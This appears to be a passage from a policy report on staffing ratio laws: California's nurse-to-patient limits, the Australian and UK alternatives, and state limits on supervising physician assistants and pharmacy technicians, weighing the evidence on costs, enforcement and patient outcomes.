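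Unions had worried that hospitals would pay for the extra nurses by dismissing assistants, leaving nurses to do the assistants' work. Raja found only limited substitution of this kind, although some earlier studies had recorded fewer assistants per patient. Spetz and colleagues had also reported a concern that well-staffed hospitals would cut back to the legal minimum. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) found that, on average, staffing had changed little by 2005 and 2006 at hospitals that had four or fewer patients per nurse before the law. Some unions also negotiated stricter limits. UNAC/UHCP's leaflet *California Nurse-Patient Staffing Ratios* lists four patients per nurse in Kaiser's medical and surgical wards, where the law allows five.

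The hospitals' objections about cost have some support, but the increase seems to have been nearer the lower end of what people expected. Spetz and colleagues had forecast that spending on registered nurses would rise by between 4.6% and 30.7%, depending on the ratios chosen. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Minimum Nurse Staffing Requirements Could Cost California Hospitals* (2001) forecast added costs of between $200,000 and $2.3 million a year for each hospital. Raja found that the wage bill per patient day on medical and surgical wards rose by 9% at affected hospitals. Wages made up a little over a third of those wards' costs, so total cost per patient day probably rose by about 3%. The forecasts and Raja's result do not measure quite the same thing.

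Affected hospitals also cut an average of 16 staffed medical and surgical beds from a base of 118, or 14%, almost as soon as the rule took effect, and the share of beds in use rose by 4.5 percentage points. Raja concludes that hospitals had been keeping spare beds and gave up some of them when each staffed bed became more expensive. That seems right for an ordinary week, since barely more than half the beds had been occupied. But with fewer spare beds, a hospital has less room for extra patients during a bad influenza season, and its wards are more likely to be full when an ambulance arrives.

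It is harder to say whether the rule closed any hospitals. Spetz and colleagues warned in 2000 that it would add to the strain on hospitals when some were already closing. Raja's sample contains only hospitals that stayed open throughout, so it cannot show whether others shut because of the ratios. Blaming the rule for any one closure would be difficult anyway, because in the same years hospitals also faced lower payments from insurers and an earthquake safety law that Spetz and colleagues expected to cost more than $20 billion by 2030.

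The regulation is rigid in that it counts patients who need very different amounts of care as equal. The limit allows no exception for a quiet night or an unusually experienced nurse, and the acuity duty can only add staff. California accepted some waste on easy shifts in return for a rule that nurses and inspectors could check by counting. It did make exceptions for some types of hospital. Raja cites a report that 38 rural hospitals obtained waivers, and county hospitals had an extra year to comply.

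### Whether patients and nurses benefited

Cook and colleagues found no improvement in outcomes. They sorted California's hospitals into four groups by the average number of patients per nurse between 2000 and 2002, then compared changes in each group up to 2005 and 2006. If the law had improved care, hospitals that started above the limit should have improved most. The number of patients per nurse did fall sharply in those hospitals. In the worst-staffed group, which had more than six patients per nurse, the average had risen from 6.6 in 2000 to 7.4 in 2002, before the law took effect.

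Cook and colleagues first examined failure to rescue. Before the law, it was generally most common where nurses had the most patients, as earlier studies would predict. It then fell in all four groups of hospitals, including those that already complied, and they found no additional improvement at the hospitals the law had forced to change. Researchers who studied only the badly staffed hospitals would have seen fewer deaths after the law and might have credited the law.

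The second outcome was bedsores, which develop when staff do not move an immobile patient often enough. Rates rose at the best-staffed hospitals and stayed about level at the worst-staffed ones. Those raw averages slightly favor the law, but Cook and colleagues again found no evidence in their full analysis that it had made patients safer. In a 2013 study that Raja cites, Mark and colleagues compared California's hospitals with those in other states and found mixed results.

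Raja's findings are more favorable. Heart-attack patients at the affected hospitals stayed 0.28 days less on average, about 5% of a stay of just over six days. A shorter stay could mean that patients recovered faster or that hospitals sent them home too early, which hospitals with fewer beds had some reason to do. Raja found no change in the share of patients who returned to hospital within 30 days, so faster recovery is more likely, although this measure would miss patients who went home early and struggled without returning. Deaths in hospital did not change either.

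Part of the disagreement comes from the years each study covered. Cook and colleagues' data end in 2006, while Raja followed patients until 2008. Raja found that stays were 2.6% shorter in the first year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 6.9% shorter after three years. Raja attributes the larger effect to nurses gaining experience, which fits the evidence that many were new. An evaluation two years after a ratio takes effect may therefore reflect the new nurses' inexperience as well as the benefit of having more nurses.

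The studies also measured different outcomes, and finding no effect on deaths is weak evidence that there was none. Deaths are rare, so a change in them is harder to detect than a modest change in length of stay, which varies for every patient. By the Pennsylvania estimates, a reduction of about one patient per nurse would have prevented roughly one death per 1,000 patients, which a study of a few hundred hospitals over two or three years could easily miss. Raja adds that patients in danger of dying have usually moved to intensive care, where the ratio did not change.

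Measurement errors may also have hidden a benefit. Discharge records did not show which ward a patient had been on, so Cook and colleagues relied on a panel of nurses who had assigned each diagnosis to a type of ward. Their staffing data also included hours that nurses spent on teaching and administration. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Cook and Raja compared hospitals within California, so their estimates exclude anything that improved care throughout the state, including the rapid growth in nurse training. Mark and colleagues' comparison with other states would pick up such changes, whether or not the ratios caused them. Neither approach is clearly better, and a drafter should expect evaluations to disagree when the groups a rule does and does not affect are as similar as two sets of Californian hospitals.

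Supporters of ratios often cite another comparison between states, by University of Pennsylvania researchers, which the Assembly Committee on Health summarises in *SB 596* (2025), its analysis of a later bill. In California, 29% of nurses reported high burnout, compared with 34% in New Jersey and 36% in Pennsylvania, and California's patients were less likely to die within 30 days of admission. But the study compared the states after California's law had taken effect, so it cannot show whether California already had lower burnout and mortality before the law.

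The same study is the source of much-quoted projections of the lives that California's ratios would save in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The researchers estimated how deaths rose with workload across hospitals, then calculated how many fewer patients would have died if nurses in the two states had carried the same workloads as nurses in California. Neither state had adopted the ratios, so the projections depend on the assumption that heavier workloads caused the whole rise in deaths.

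The evidence that nurses themselves benefited is more direct. Leigh, in *Higher nurse-to-patient ratio law improves nurse injury rates by one-third*, credits the law with a large reduction in workplace injuries. Together with the burnout figures, this gives some support to the unions' argument that ratios help keep nurses in hospital jobs.

### Compliance and enforcement

For most of the rule's history the state had few ways to punish a breach. According to Cook and colleagues, the department could at first require a hospital to write an "action plan" but could not fine it for missing the ratio or set a deadline for complying. Raja notes that fines were possible if a shortage put patients in immediate jeopardy. Unions told nurses to report breaches to the department, which then issued citations.

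Even so, most hospitals appear to have complied. Only seven of the 212 in Raja's sample were over the limit on average in 2006, and Raja suggests that fear of bad publicity may explain this. But yearly averages are a poor test of compliance, because the rule forbids averaging and a hospital that was under the limit on average could still have been over it every Saturday night.

In 2019 the legislature set fines of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, which the department began issuing in 2020. The legislature also required regular inspections to check compliance with the ratios. A hospital is not fined if it shows that the change in staffing needs was unpredictable and uncontrollable, that it tried promptly to restore the ratio, and that it exhausted its on-call list of nurses and also used its charge nurse.

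The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 596* (2025) reports that over three years the department received 1,328 complaints and hospital reports about the ratios, some of them about the same shift, and substantiated 1,099. It required a correction plan for every substantiated violation but fined hospitals in only 25 cases, about one in 44. Even if every fine had been $30,000, the average would be less than $700 per substantiated violation, probably less than the cost of bringing in another registered nurse for the shift. The figures do not show how many of the other hospitals qualified for the exemption. A state database listed 13 fines totalling $345,000 by June 2024. Since each was either $15,000 or $30,000, ten must have been $30,000 fines for repeat violations.

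Almost all the known violations came to light because someone complained. Of the 1,099 substantiated cases, hospitals had reported only 28 themselves. The California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022) told hospitals that no specific rule required them to notify the state when they failed to meet the ratios, although the department wanted to hear about sudden staffing emergencies. Routine licence-renewal inspections happen only every three years, so enforcement between inspections depends mainly on whether nurses are willing to report their employers.

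Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 596 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The unions that sponsored it had complained that some hospitals telephoned a few nurses who were not on call and then claimed to have exhausted their on-call list. The list may now include only nurses scheduled to be on call for that unit and shift, or assigned to a pool that covers shortages. The unions had also complained that the state treated breaches on several days as one violation. Each day now counts separately, and *AFL 26-04* (2026), a letter from the California Department of Public Health to hospitals, explains that a shift that breaches the ratio both before and after midnight counts as two violations.

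Hospitals opposed the bill, citing cost and flexibility. Most contracts pay nurses half their hourly rate for being on call, and time and a half if they are called in. Hospitals also argued that a uniform definition ignored differences between nursing specialties and conflicted with existing union agreements. The bill's author replied that a hospital would need a real on-call list only if it wanted to claim the exemption. The final text supports that reply, because legislators had removed an earlier requirement for an on-call list equal to at least 10% of a hospital's registered nurses. They also removed deadlines for investigating complaints. SB 596 makes the exemption harder to abuse and repeated breaches more expensive, but it does little to make the state more likely to discover a breach or impose a fine.

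The longest delay was for psychiatric hospitals, which AB 394 also required to have ratios. In 2025 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported violence, neglect and self-harm at for-profit psychiatric hospitals, and the legislature ordered the department to issue emergency rules. The rules took effect on 1 June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), more than 24 years after the law's original deadline. Working Nurse, a trade magazine, reports that hospitals may no longer average staffing across shifts, and that only licensed staff count, at least half of whom must be registered nurses.

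A law that leaves the number to an agency should say what happens if the agency sets none, for instance by setting a default limit. A limit that applies at every moment also needs a rule for who takes over during breaks and a record of who was responsible for what, because an average can hide hours when nobody had enough time.

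## Other forms of staffing law: Victoria, Queensland, Wales and Scotland

California limits how many patients each nurse may have at every moment. A ward with 32 patients would need seven nurses there, day and night, because six could take only 30. Four other jurisdictions chose more flexible rules. The Australian state of Victoria fixes the number of nurses on a ward but lets the ward divide the patients among them, and Queensland fixes an average. Wales requires hospitals to calculate the right number of nurses by a set method, and Scotland requires appropriate staffing without setting a number.

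### Victoria's ratios by ward, hospital and shift

Victoria's ratios began in 2000 as part of the employment agreement for nurses in public hospitals. The nurses' union had to defend them in later rounds of bargaining, under governments of both main parties. Daniel Andrews, then opposition leader, promised before the 2014 election to put them into law. His party won, and parliament passed the Safe Patient Care Act 2015. The Act covers many kinds of ward in public hospitals but does not apply to private hospitals.

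The ratio on a medical or surgical ward depends on the shift and on the hospital's level, which runs from 1 for the largest hospitals to 4 for the smallest. The nurses' union, ANMF (Vic Branch), lists the ratios in *Improved ratios for 26 public hospitals FAQs*.

| Hospital level | Patients per nurse, morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
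| 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

Most wards also need a nurse in charge, who is not counted in these numbers. Specialist wards have their own ratios, such as one nurse to three patients for acute stroke.

Patients rarely divide evenly among nurses, so the law needs a rounding rule. The Victorian Department of Health and Human Services' *Guide to implementation of amendments to the Safe Patient Care* (2020) gives the example of a ward with 32 patients on an afternoon shift in a level 3 hospital. At one nurse to six patients, five nurses cover 30 patients and two are left over. Under the original rule, a hospital could leave out the extra nurse if the remaining patients needed no more than half of one nurse's time and care stayed safe. Two patients need a third of a nurse's time, so the ward could run with five nurses, who would have 6.4 patients each, above the limit of six. Amendments between 2019 and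 2023 abolished this option. The ward now needs six nurses and one in charge, and each of the six has 5.3 patients on average.

Victoria's ratio applies to the ward as a whole, whereas California's limit applies to each nurse. On a ward with 28 patients and a ratio of one to four, the nurse in charge could give nine very ill patients to three nurses, four patients to a fourth, and the other 15 to the remaining three, who would have five each. The hospital would still comply because the ward had seven nurses. This lets the ward give sicker patients more nursing time without extra staff, which California's rule does not. It also makes a nurse's protection depend on the judgment of whoever divides the work.

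Hospitals must calculate a combined staffing requirement for wards that mix different kinds of patient, and publish the result. Austin Health, which runs hospitals in Melbourne, has a ward with four stroke beds and 23 general medical beds. By day the stroke beds need one nurse to three patients, or 1.33 nurses, and the medical beds need one to four, or 5.75. The total is 7.08, which the hospital rounds up to eight. At night the medical ratio falls to one to eight, so the total is 4.21 and the ward needs five nurses. If a hospital fails to declare a mixed ward, the strictest ratio applies to every bed. Austin Health's ward would then need nine nurses on every shift, almost twice as many as it now needs at night, so hospitals have a good reason to declare their mixed wards.

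Victoria has tightened its ratios three times since 2015, and each time it gave hospitals time to recruit. The latest amendments include one nurse per bed in intensive care for the sickest patients. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Guide to implementation of the Safe Patient Care* (2025), hospitals first had to provide 25% of each increase, then 75% from December 2025 and all of it from July 2026. Nobody could bring a dispute over a stage until the next one began, so during the 75% stage a hospital risked a dispute only if it fell short of 25%. Hospitals had to keep rosters and payroll data as proof and explain any missed target to the department. One reason the department suggests is that staff had moved to satisfy another ratio, which means a ratio on one ward can take nurses away from another.

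The ANMF (Vic Branch) acknowledges that the new intensive care ratio only made existing practice compulsory. The ratio still prevents hospitals from cutting staff later, but a study comparing patients before and after such a rule would probably find no change.

The hospital levels have caused more trouble than the ratios. Lawmakers named the hospitals at each level in the Act and rarely moved one, even as some grew much busier. A review by the department and the union used data on bed days, emergency visits and other activity, and concluded in 2026 that 26 public hospitals should move into a higher category. Wonthaggi Hospital would go from level 4 to level 2, so a morning shift with 28 patients would need seven nurses instead of five. The union estimates that the changes would require 253 full-time nurses, at a cost of A$109.7 million. The government promised that no hospital would drop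 a level, so the review could only raise staffing. The Victorian Department of Health's *Nursing and midwifery* page records that the lower house passed the changes on 28 July 2026. Once the upper house approves them, they will take effect in stages from 2027 to 2029.

### Queensland's average, and what happened to patients

Since July 2016 Queensland has required an average of one nurse to four patients on morning and afternoon shifts, and one to seven at night, on adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. The 32-patient ward would need eight nurses by day and five at night. Hospitals must also follow an older workload-planning system, so the ratio is a minimum, as in California. Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios* describes the law's extension to adult mental health wards in 2019. In 2020 the state set a minimum number of daily care hours per resident in public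 homes for older people.

*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared the 27 hospitals covered by the law with 28 Queensland hospitals that were not covered but treated similar patients. The researchers measured deaths within 30 days, readmissions within seven days and length of stay for 231,902 patients before the law and 257,253 two years after it. They used surveys of 17,010 nurses to determine the number of patients per nurse.

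After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals under the law (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.84 to 0.95). They rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, although that increase could be due to chance (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.17). Readmissions did not change under the law and rose by 6% in the comparison hospitals. Stays became shorter in both groups, but by about 5% more under the law. As in California, the readmission figures give no sign that hospitals shortened stays by sending people home too early.

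Staffing also improved, mostly in hospitals under the law. Of the 36 hospitals with reliable staffing data, 30 had more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the law, and 21 did two years later. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, 7% lower odds of readmission and 3% shorter stays. The figure for deaths nearly matches those from Aiken's earlier studies in Pennsylvania and Europe, but this study is stronger evidence because it followed the same hospitals as their staffing changed.

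The researchers estimated that the law avoided 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in hospital. The extra nurses cost an estimated A$33 million, against savings of about A$69 million, nearly all from shorter stays, or roughly A$2,300 for each day avoided. However, a hospital saves that much only if it closes the bed or spends less on it. If another patient takes the bed, waiting times get shorter but the health budget may not fall. Even with no savings, the law would have cost about A$230,000 for each death avoided.

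The government chose which hospitals to include in the study, and they were larger, with an average of about 5,300 patients in the first period compared with 3,200 in the others. Large hospitals may have improved for reasons unrelated to nursing. The study covers only two periods, so it cannot show whether deaths in the two groups were already diverging before 2016. That matters more than usual because the gap seems bigger than the staffing change can explain. Dividing 0.89 by 1.07 gives 0.83, meaning the odds of death fell by 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. At 7% per patient, hospitals would have had to cut each nurse's load by about two and a half patients to produce that drop. A one-to-four rule is unlikely to have cut it that much, since most of the hospitals had somewhat more than four patients per nurse. Chance or other improvements probably account for part of the gap.

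The staffing figures are also less reliable than the death records. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the same research, gives response rates of 32% before the law and 27% after it. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough replies to measure staffing reliably, and the link between staffing and deaths only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Queensland Health helped pay for the study, though the researchers state that the conclusions are their own.

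Nurses' survey answers support missed care as part of the explanation. Before the law, nearly one in three said there were too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. Afterwards, each one-patient reduction per nurse was associated with 13% lower odds of reporting too little time to notice such changes and 16% lower odds of reporting too little time to finish necessary care. As with burnout in Pennsylvania, these answers come from the same survey as the staffing figures, so they are weaker evidence than the data on deaths.

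Despite these problems, the Queensland study is the best evidence that a ratio law can save lives. It had a comparison group and took deaths from official records, and the changes it found in staffing and deaths both support that conclusion. The 17% relative fall is probably too high an estimate of the effect of staffing alone, and the 7% per patient is a safer figure for planning.

### Wales and Scotland: duties without a fixed ratio

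The Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act 2016 requires each health board, the public body that runs hospitals in an area, to appoint someone to calculate how many nurses each ward needs. This requirement has applied to adult medical and surgical wards since April 2018 and to children's wards since October 2021. The appointed person must exercise professional judgment and consider the estimate from a workforce planning tool, which scores patients' acuity. They must also consider how sensitive patients' well-being is to nursing, which boards judge from problems such as falls, bedsores and medication errors. The board must then take all reasonable steps to maintain the calculated level, and must tell patients what it is.

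In Wales, the number of nurses the 32-patient ward needs depends on who the patients are. That is the main advantage of the method, since a ward full of very ill people should get more nurses than one where most patients are nearly ready to go home. Wales also has one method for all its hospitals, whereas California lets each hospital design its own. The disadvantage is that the board that pays the nurses also calculates how many it needs. A board that misses its own number has not broken the law if it took reasonable steps, and the Act sets no fine.

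Accountability in Wales depends on reports that boards must send to ministers every three years, stating how far they maintained the staffing levels, what harm followed when they did not, and what they did about it. During the first period, from 2018 to 2021, boards had no common electronic system for recording whether each shift met its calculated level, so their reports described their efforts to comply better than their actual compliance. The pandemic made the results even harder to interpret because it changed the use of many wards in the last year of the period.

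Scotland's duty is broader and vaguer. Under the Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019, in force since 1 April 2024, health boards must at all times have suitably qualified staff in appropriate numbers for safe, high-quality care. The duty covers doctors and other clinical professions as well as nurses, so a board cannot meet it by cutting other staff to pay for nurses. The Act places similar duties on care homes and other care services.

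The Act prescribes procedures to make this general duty practical. Boards must assess staffing risks as they arise, and any member of staff can report a risk. The clinical leader on duty must reduce the risk if possible or refer it to someone more senior. Decision-makers must tell the staff concerned what they decided and why, and staff can record their disagreement. In certain settings, such as adult wards, boards must also follow a common method that combines planning tools with professional judgment. Healthcare Improvement Scotland, a public body, monitors compliance.

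On the 32-patient ward, a Scottish nurse who thinks five nurses are too few has a right to an answer, but the law sets no number she can cite. One advantage of this procedure over a ratio is that it can catch a shortage a headcount would miss, such as six inexperienced nurses looking after unusually sick patients. But it relies on overworked people stopping to report a problem. Boards produced their first annual reports under the Act in 2025. It is too early to tell from them whether the law has increased staffing, and boards have some incentive to judge themselves generously.

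### Whether employers comply

Most American states that legislated after California avoided ratios. According to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*, twelve of them had passed laws requiring hospitals to have a committee responsible for staffing plans or to disclose their staffing levels. Committees let nurses who know a ward influence its staffing, and hospitals prefer them to ratios because no outsider sets the number. But a committee's plan protects patients only if the hospital has to follow it. Oregon relied on committees for years before its legislature added fixed ratios in 2023, starting at five patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards and falling to four in June 2026.

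It is hard to tell what committee laws achieved, because staffing was rising anyway. Registered nursing hours per patient per day on general wards across the United States grew by 22.9% between 2004 and 2011.

South Korea has a legal staffing ratio but has not enforced it consistently. Its Medical Service Act requires two nurses for every five patients, which looks much stricter than one to four, but the rule counts a hospital's whole nursing staff, not just the nurses on duty. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least four nurses on 40-hour weeks, so the rule allows more than ten patients per nurse on duty. Even so, *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* found that 32.3% of the hospitals it covered did not comply, and cites a compliance rate of 63% among larger hospitals in 2013. Even a lenient ratio does not guarantee compliance if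 breaking it has few consequences.

Nursing homes must usually provide a minimum number of hours of care per resident per day. In July 2018 California raised its minimum from 3.2 hours to 3.5, of which nursing aides, who wash, dress and feed residents, must provide 2.4. A home with 100 residents needs 240 aide hours a day, or 30 eight-hour shifts. About 70% of homes met the new requirement for aides. Some of the others had waivers, which the state could grant where workers were scarce. A daily total is easier to satisfy than a hospital ratio, since a home can meet it with plenty of aides in the morning and very few at night.

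The federal government tried to set a national minimum for nursing home staffing and failed. In May 2024 the agency that runs Medicare issued a rule that would have required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse on site at all times. Nursing home operators and several states sued, arguing that Congress had already settled the matter by requiring a registered nurse for only eight hours a day and otherwise "sufficient" staff. A federal judge in Texas struck down the main provisions in April 2025, and another in Iowa did the same in June. In July, Congress barred enforcement until the end of September 2034, and the agency repealed the provisions that December. By contrast, California's legislature had expressly ordered the state's health department to set hospital ratios.

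### What the research shows about ratio laws as a whole

Researchers have published at least seven systematic reviews of mandatory ratios, and as many other reviews and discussion papers. There is less evidence than the number of publications suggests, because the 14 publications cover only 36 studies between them and only four of the reviews are of high quality.

Ratio laws reduced the number of patients per nurse and increased both registered nursing hours and registered nurses' share of care. The fear that hospitals would meet the ratios by hiring less qualified nurses therefore proved largely wrong, although California's hospitals did use vocational nurses for part of the increase in staffing.

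Most studies found no statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes, with Queensland the main exception. Some found fewer infections or less failure to rescue, but only in hospitals that had started with few nurses. Nurses generally reported less burnout and more satisfaction where workloads were lower, but the evidence on whether fewer of them left their jobs is inconsistent. Costs rose in California, while savings exceeded costs in Queensland, so the financial effect probably depends on how much a hospital has to increase staffing and on how researchers value a day in hospital.

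Some of the disappointing results may reflect poor measurement. Many Californian studies used 2003 as the year before the law, when hospitals were already hiring to prepare for it, which would hide part of any benefit. Most studies also took staffing from nurses' questionnaires and averaged it over whole hospitals, so they could not link individual patients to the staffing on their own wards. The day-by-day studies of English wards did this better, but no ratio law applied there. Nobody seems to have followed individual patients, shift by shift, before and after a ratio takes effect.

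A law that sets different limits for different categories of supervisor should include a date for reviewing the categories, because Victoria's categories fell out of date while its ratios were still improving. If the law lets employers calculate their own limits, it should require shift-by-shift records from the first day, which Wales lacked.

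## Limiting how many people one licensee oversees: physician assistants, nurse practitioners and pharmacy technicians

Many American states limit how many assistants or technicians one physician or pharmacist may supervise. These ratios protect patients less directly than limits on how many patients a nurse may care for, because they don't limit how many cases each assistant or technician handles. Recent legal changes have mostly raised or removed the limits.

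### What the limits count

Physician assistants examine patients, diagnose illnesses and prescribe medicines under an agreement with a physician. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training who do much of the same work. In California a physician may supervise up to eight physician assistants "at any one time", so the limit applies only to those working at a given moment. A clinic could employ 16 under one physician if eight worked on weekdays and the other eight at weekends.

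Texas limits each physician to seven full-time equivalents, counting physician assistants and nurse practitioners together. A physician could therefore supervise 14 half-time assistants at once if they all worked the same mornings. The Texas method better limits the total amount of supervision in a week, while California's better limits how many people might need the physician in the same hour.

Supervision of a physician assistant usually begins with a written practice agreement that sets out what the assistant may do. California also requires the supervising physician to hold a current, unrestricted licence and to be available to the assistant for consultation, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains in *New California Law Increases Maximum Physician-to-PA Supervision Ratio*. The physician can usually consult by telephone. Some states and some agreements also require the physician to review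 a share of the assistant's charts. Apart from chart review, these duties take no fixed amount of time, and some physicians take little part in the work after signing the agreement.

A supervisor's availability for consultation helps only when the assistant recognises a problem and calls. An assistant who has mistaken a heart attack for indigestion has no reason to call. Chart review can catch such errors, but the time it takes grows with the number of patients.

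A cap on the number of physician assistants one physician supervises does not limit how much work those assistants do. If eight assistants each saw 20 patients a day, a physician who spent one minute reviewing each of the 160 visits would need 2 hours and 40 minutes. Under California's old limit of four assistants, the same review would have taken 1 hour and 20 minutes. But if those four worked in a busy urgent-care clinic and each saw 40 patients, they would also handle 160 visits, and the review would again take 2 hours and 40 minutes.

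The physician could instead read one chart in ten and spend five minutes on each. That would take 80 minutes a day for eight assistants, and nobody would check the other 144 visits. Either way, the number of assistants matters less than the number of visits and the share the physician reviews. The limits in California, Florida and New York do not set either one.

### How far states have raised the limits

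Four recent changes show the direction of the law on physician assistants.

| State | Previous limit per physician | New limit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 4 | 10 | signed June 2021 |
| New York, outpatient and private practices | 4 | 6 | signed 2024 |
| California | 4 | 8 | in force January 2026 |
| Kansas | a fixed number | none, each practice decides | in force January 2027 |

Florida made the largest increase and changed other rules in the same law. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that physician assistants no longer have to tell patients of their right to see a physician before the assistant prescribes. They may also bill insurers directly and supervise medical assistants, who do routine clinical and office tasks. A Florida physician with ten physician assistants may therefore also have medical assistants working under them, and the limit of ten does not count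 these staff. The ACR's Florida chapter opposed the law.

New York raised its limit to six physician assistants per physician to shorten waits, which the change's sponsor, Senator Rachel May, said were often unacceptably long in her district. Messineo (2024), in *Senator May's Bill to Broaden Practice for Physician Assistants*, adds that hospitals already followed a limit of six. But hospitals have other physicians in the building whom an assistant can ask for help, while a private practice may have only one physician. A limit that works in a hospital may therefore be too high for a small clinic.

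California's limit of eight also came from a narrower setting. Since 2024, a physician had been able to supervise up to eight physician assistants if they were doing health evaluations in patients' homes. Assembly Bill 1501 extended that limit to all settings (Physician Assistant Board, 2025). The same limit applies to home evaluations, which are usually planned in advance, and to emergency departments, where an assistant may need an answer within minutes.

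The legislature ordered a review of practice agreements to compare how other states use them and assess their effects on patient care, efficiency and oversight. The review could lead to better rules on what supervision involves, but the increase will come first. Insurers may require closer supervision than the state does. Hooper Lundy advises employers that they need not adopt the maximum, and warns that a higher ratio could leave supervising physicians less available and less able to provide oversight.

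Kansas went further with a law, signed in April 2026 after a 40–0 vote in the state Senate, that leaves the number of assistants to each practice (AAPA, *Kansas Moves from 'Supervision' to 'Collaboration'*, 2026). After 4,000 clinical hours, or about two years of full-time work, assistants move from "supervision" to "collaboration" and become responsible for the care they provide. The physician need not be present in either case. The law removed the numerical limit even for assistants with fewer than 4,000 hours, who presumably need the most help.

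### Nurse practitioners and practice without a physician

A state can also make a supervision ratio irrelevant by dropping the requirement for a supervisor. Many states let nurse practitioners practice without a physician's involvement, in some cases only after a set number of hours in practice. Others, such as Texas, still require a physician's involvement and count nurse practitioners towards the physician's limit.

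The American Medical Association's *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025) gives examples of the hours of experience that legislatures have chosen to require. Oklahoma now lets nurse practitioners prescribe independently after 6,240 hours of supervision by a physician in the same specialty, or three years of 40-hour weeks. The rule excludes Schedule II drugs, which include many strong opioids. The legislature enacted it over the governor's veto. Wisconsin's legislature passed a bill requiring 3,840 hours of professional nursing and 3,840 more in the advanced role.

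Physician assistants have gained similar exemptions. North Carolina no longer requires supervision for those with more than 4,000 hours of clinical experience, including more than 1,000 in their specialty, if they work in a team-based setting such as a hospital or a practice that physicians mostly own. South Dakota's bill first required 2,080 hours, or one year, and its final version required 6,000. Such a large change suggests that legislators negotiated the number rather than deriving it from evidence about when assistants can safely work unsupervised.

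The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, campaigns against most of these bills. By its count, 33 of at least 50 bills on nurse practitioners in 2025 failed outright, as did 22 of at least 30 on physician assistants. But a defeated bill can return the next year, and South Dakota passed its law after rejecting similar ones three years in a row. If few states tighten their rules, the rules will loosen over time even though most attempts to loosen them fail.

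### The case for and against a limit on physicians

Physicians argue that patients are safer when a physician is involved in their care, because assistants and nurse practitioners have less training. The American Medical Association argues that the bills it opposed "threatened patient safety". For those who accept this argument, a limit on numbers follows fairly easily, since a physician with 20 assistants can hardly know what each of them is doing. Those who think an experienced assistant needs no supervision see no benefit in a limit. Much of the dispute over ratios is therefore about whether supervision is necessary.

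The American Academy of Physician Associates (AAPA), which prefers "associate" to "assistant", argues that teams now deliver most care and that the people running a practice know best how many assistants a physician can work with. This argument is persuasive where the physicians decide, but weaker where an employer does, because the employer saves money by having fewer supervising physicians. A company with 16 assistants on duty in California needed four supervising physicians before 2026 and now needs two. Both professions also have a financial interest in the outcome. Physicians may lose patients to independent assistants, and assistants can earn more and change jobs more easily without a supervisor.

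Access to care is the strongest argument for raising a limit, but a higher limit helps only clinics that had reached the old one. Raising a limit of four lets a rural clinic with one physician and four assistants hire a fifth, but it doesn't help a clinic that could find only two. Florida, New York and California changed the limit for every practice of the kind their laws covered, not just those in areas short of physicians.

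Neither side has relied on evidence about the ratio itself. The American Medical Association's summary, AAPA's account of the Kansas law and the statement from Senator May's office cite no study comparing patients of physicians who supervised four assistants with patients of physicians who supervised eight. Studies comparing nurse practitioners' patients with physicians' patients do not settle the question, because they test who provides the care, not how many people one physician can oversee.

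The recent changes could supply better evidence on quality, access and cost, but some would be hard to interpret. If missed diagnoses rose in Florida after 2021, a researcher could not easily tell whether the higher limit or the other new freedoms in the same law caused the rise. Kansas will change the limit, the assistants' responsibility and the rules on what they may do at the same time. California is the best candidate for a study, because it raised the limit for physician assistants without changing its other rules on supervising them. The study would compare practices that were already at four assistants per physician with practices well below that level, before and after January 2026. It would need records of which physician supervised which assistant each day, and enough patients to detect uncommon errors.

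### Pharmacy technicians

Pharmacy technicians count, package and label medicines and handle insurance claims, and a pharmacist checks their work. Their tasks are more uniform than those of physician assistants, and the pharmacist is normally in the same room. Even so, states disagree more about how many technicians one pharmacist should supervise than about almost any other ratio described so far.

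*Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements* (Broughel and Yatsyshina, 2021) compares all 50 states' limits on technicians per pharmacist in 2016 and 2020. The number of states with no limit rose from 18 to 22. Of the 14 states that changed their rules, nine relaxed their limits, four removed them and only Tennessee tightened its basic limit. In 2020, limits ranged from two technicians per pharmacist in seven states, most of which allowed exceptions, to eight in Florida pharmacies that did not dispense medicines.

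Some of these limits vary with the task or the technicians' qualifications. New York allowed two technicians per pharmacist for work that required a licence and four for work that did not. Colorado allowed six, but if more than three were on duty, most had to be certified. Florida allowed three technicians preparing sterile medicines, such as injections, and up to six doing other work. Such rules fit the risks better than a single number, but an inspector has to know what each technician was doing as well as how many were present.

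Washington limited each pharmacist to three technicians until 2019. The commission that reviewed the limit concluded that ratios based only on the type of pharmacy were arbitrary and could prevent pharmacies from using technicians in new ways. Washington now requires the pharmacy's responsible manager to make sure that the pharmacists on duty can satisfactorily supervise the technicians. This standard is more adaptable than a fixed number, but an inspector who finds one pharmacist with seven technicians must now prove that the supervision was unsatisfactory.

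### California's 2025 review

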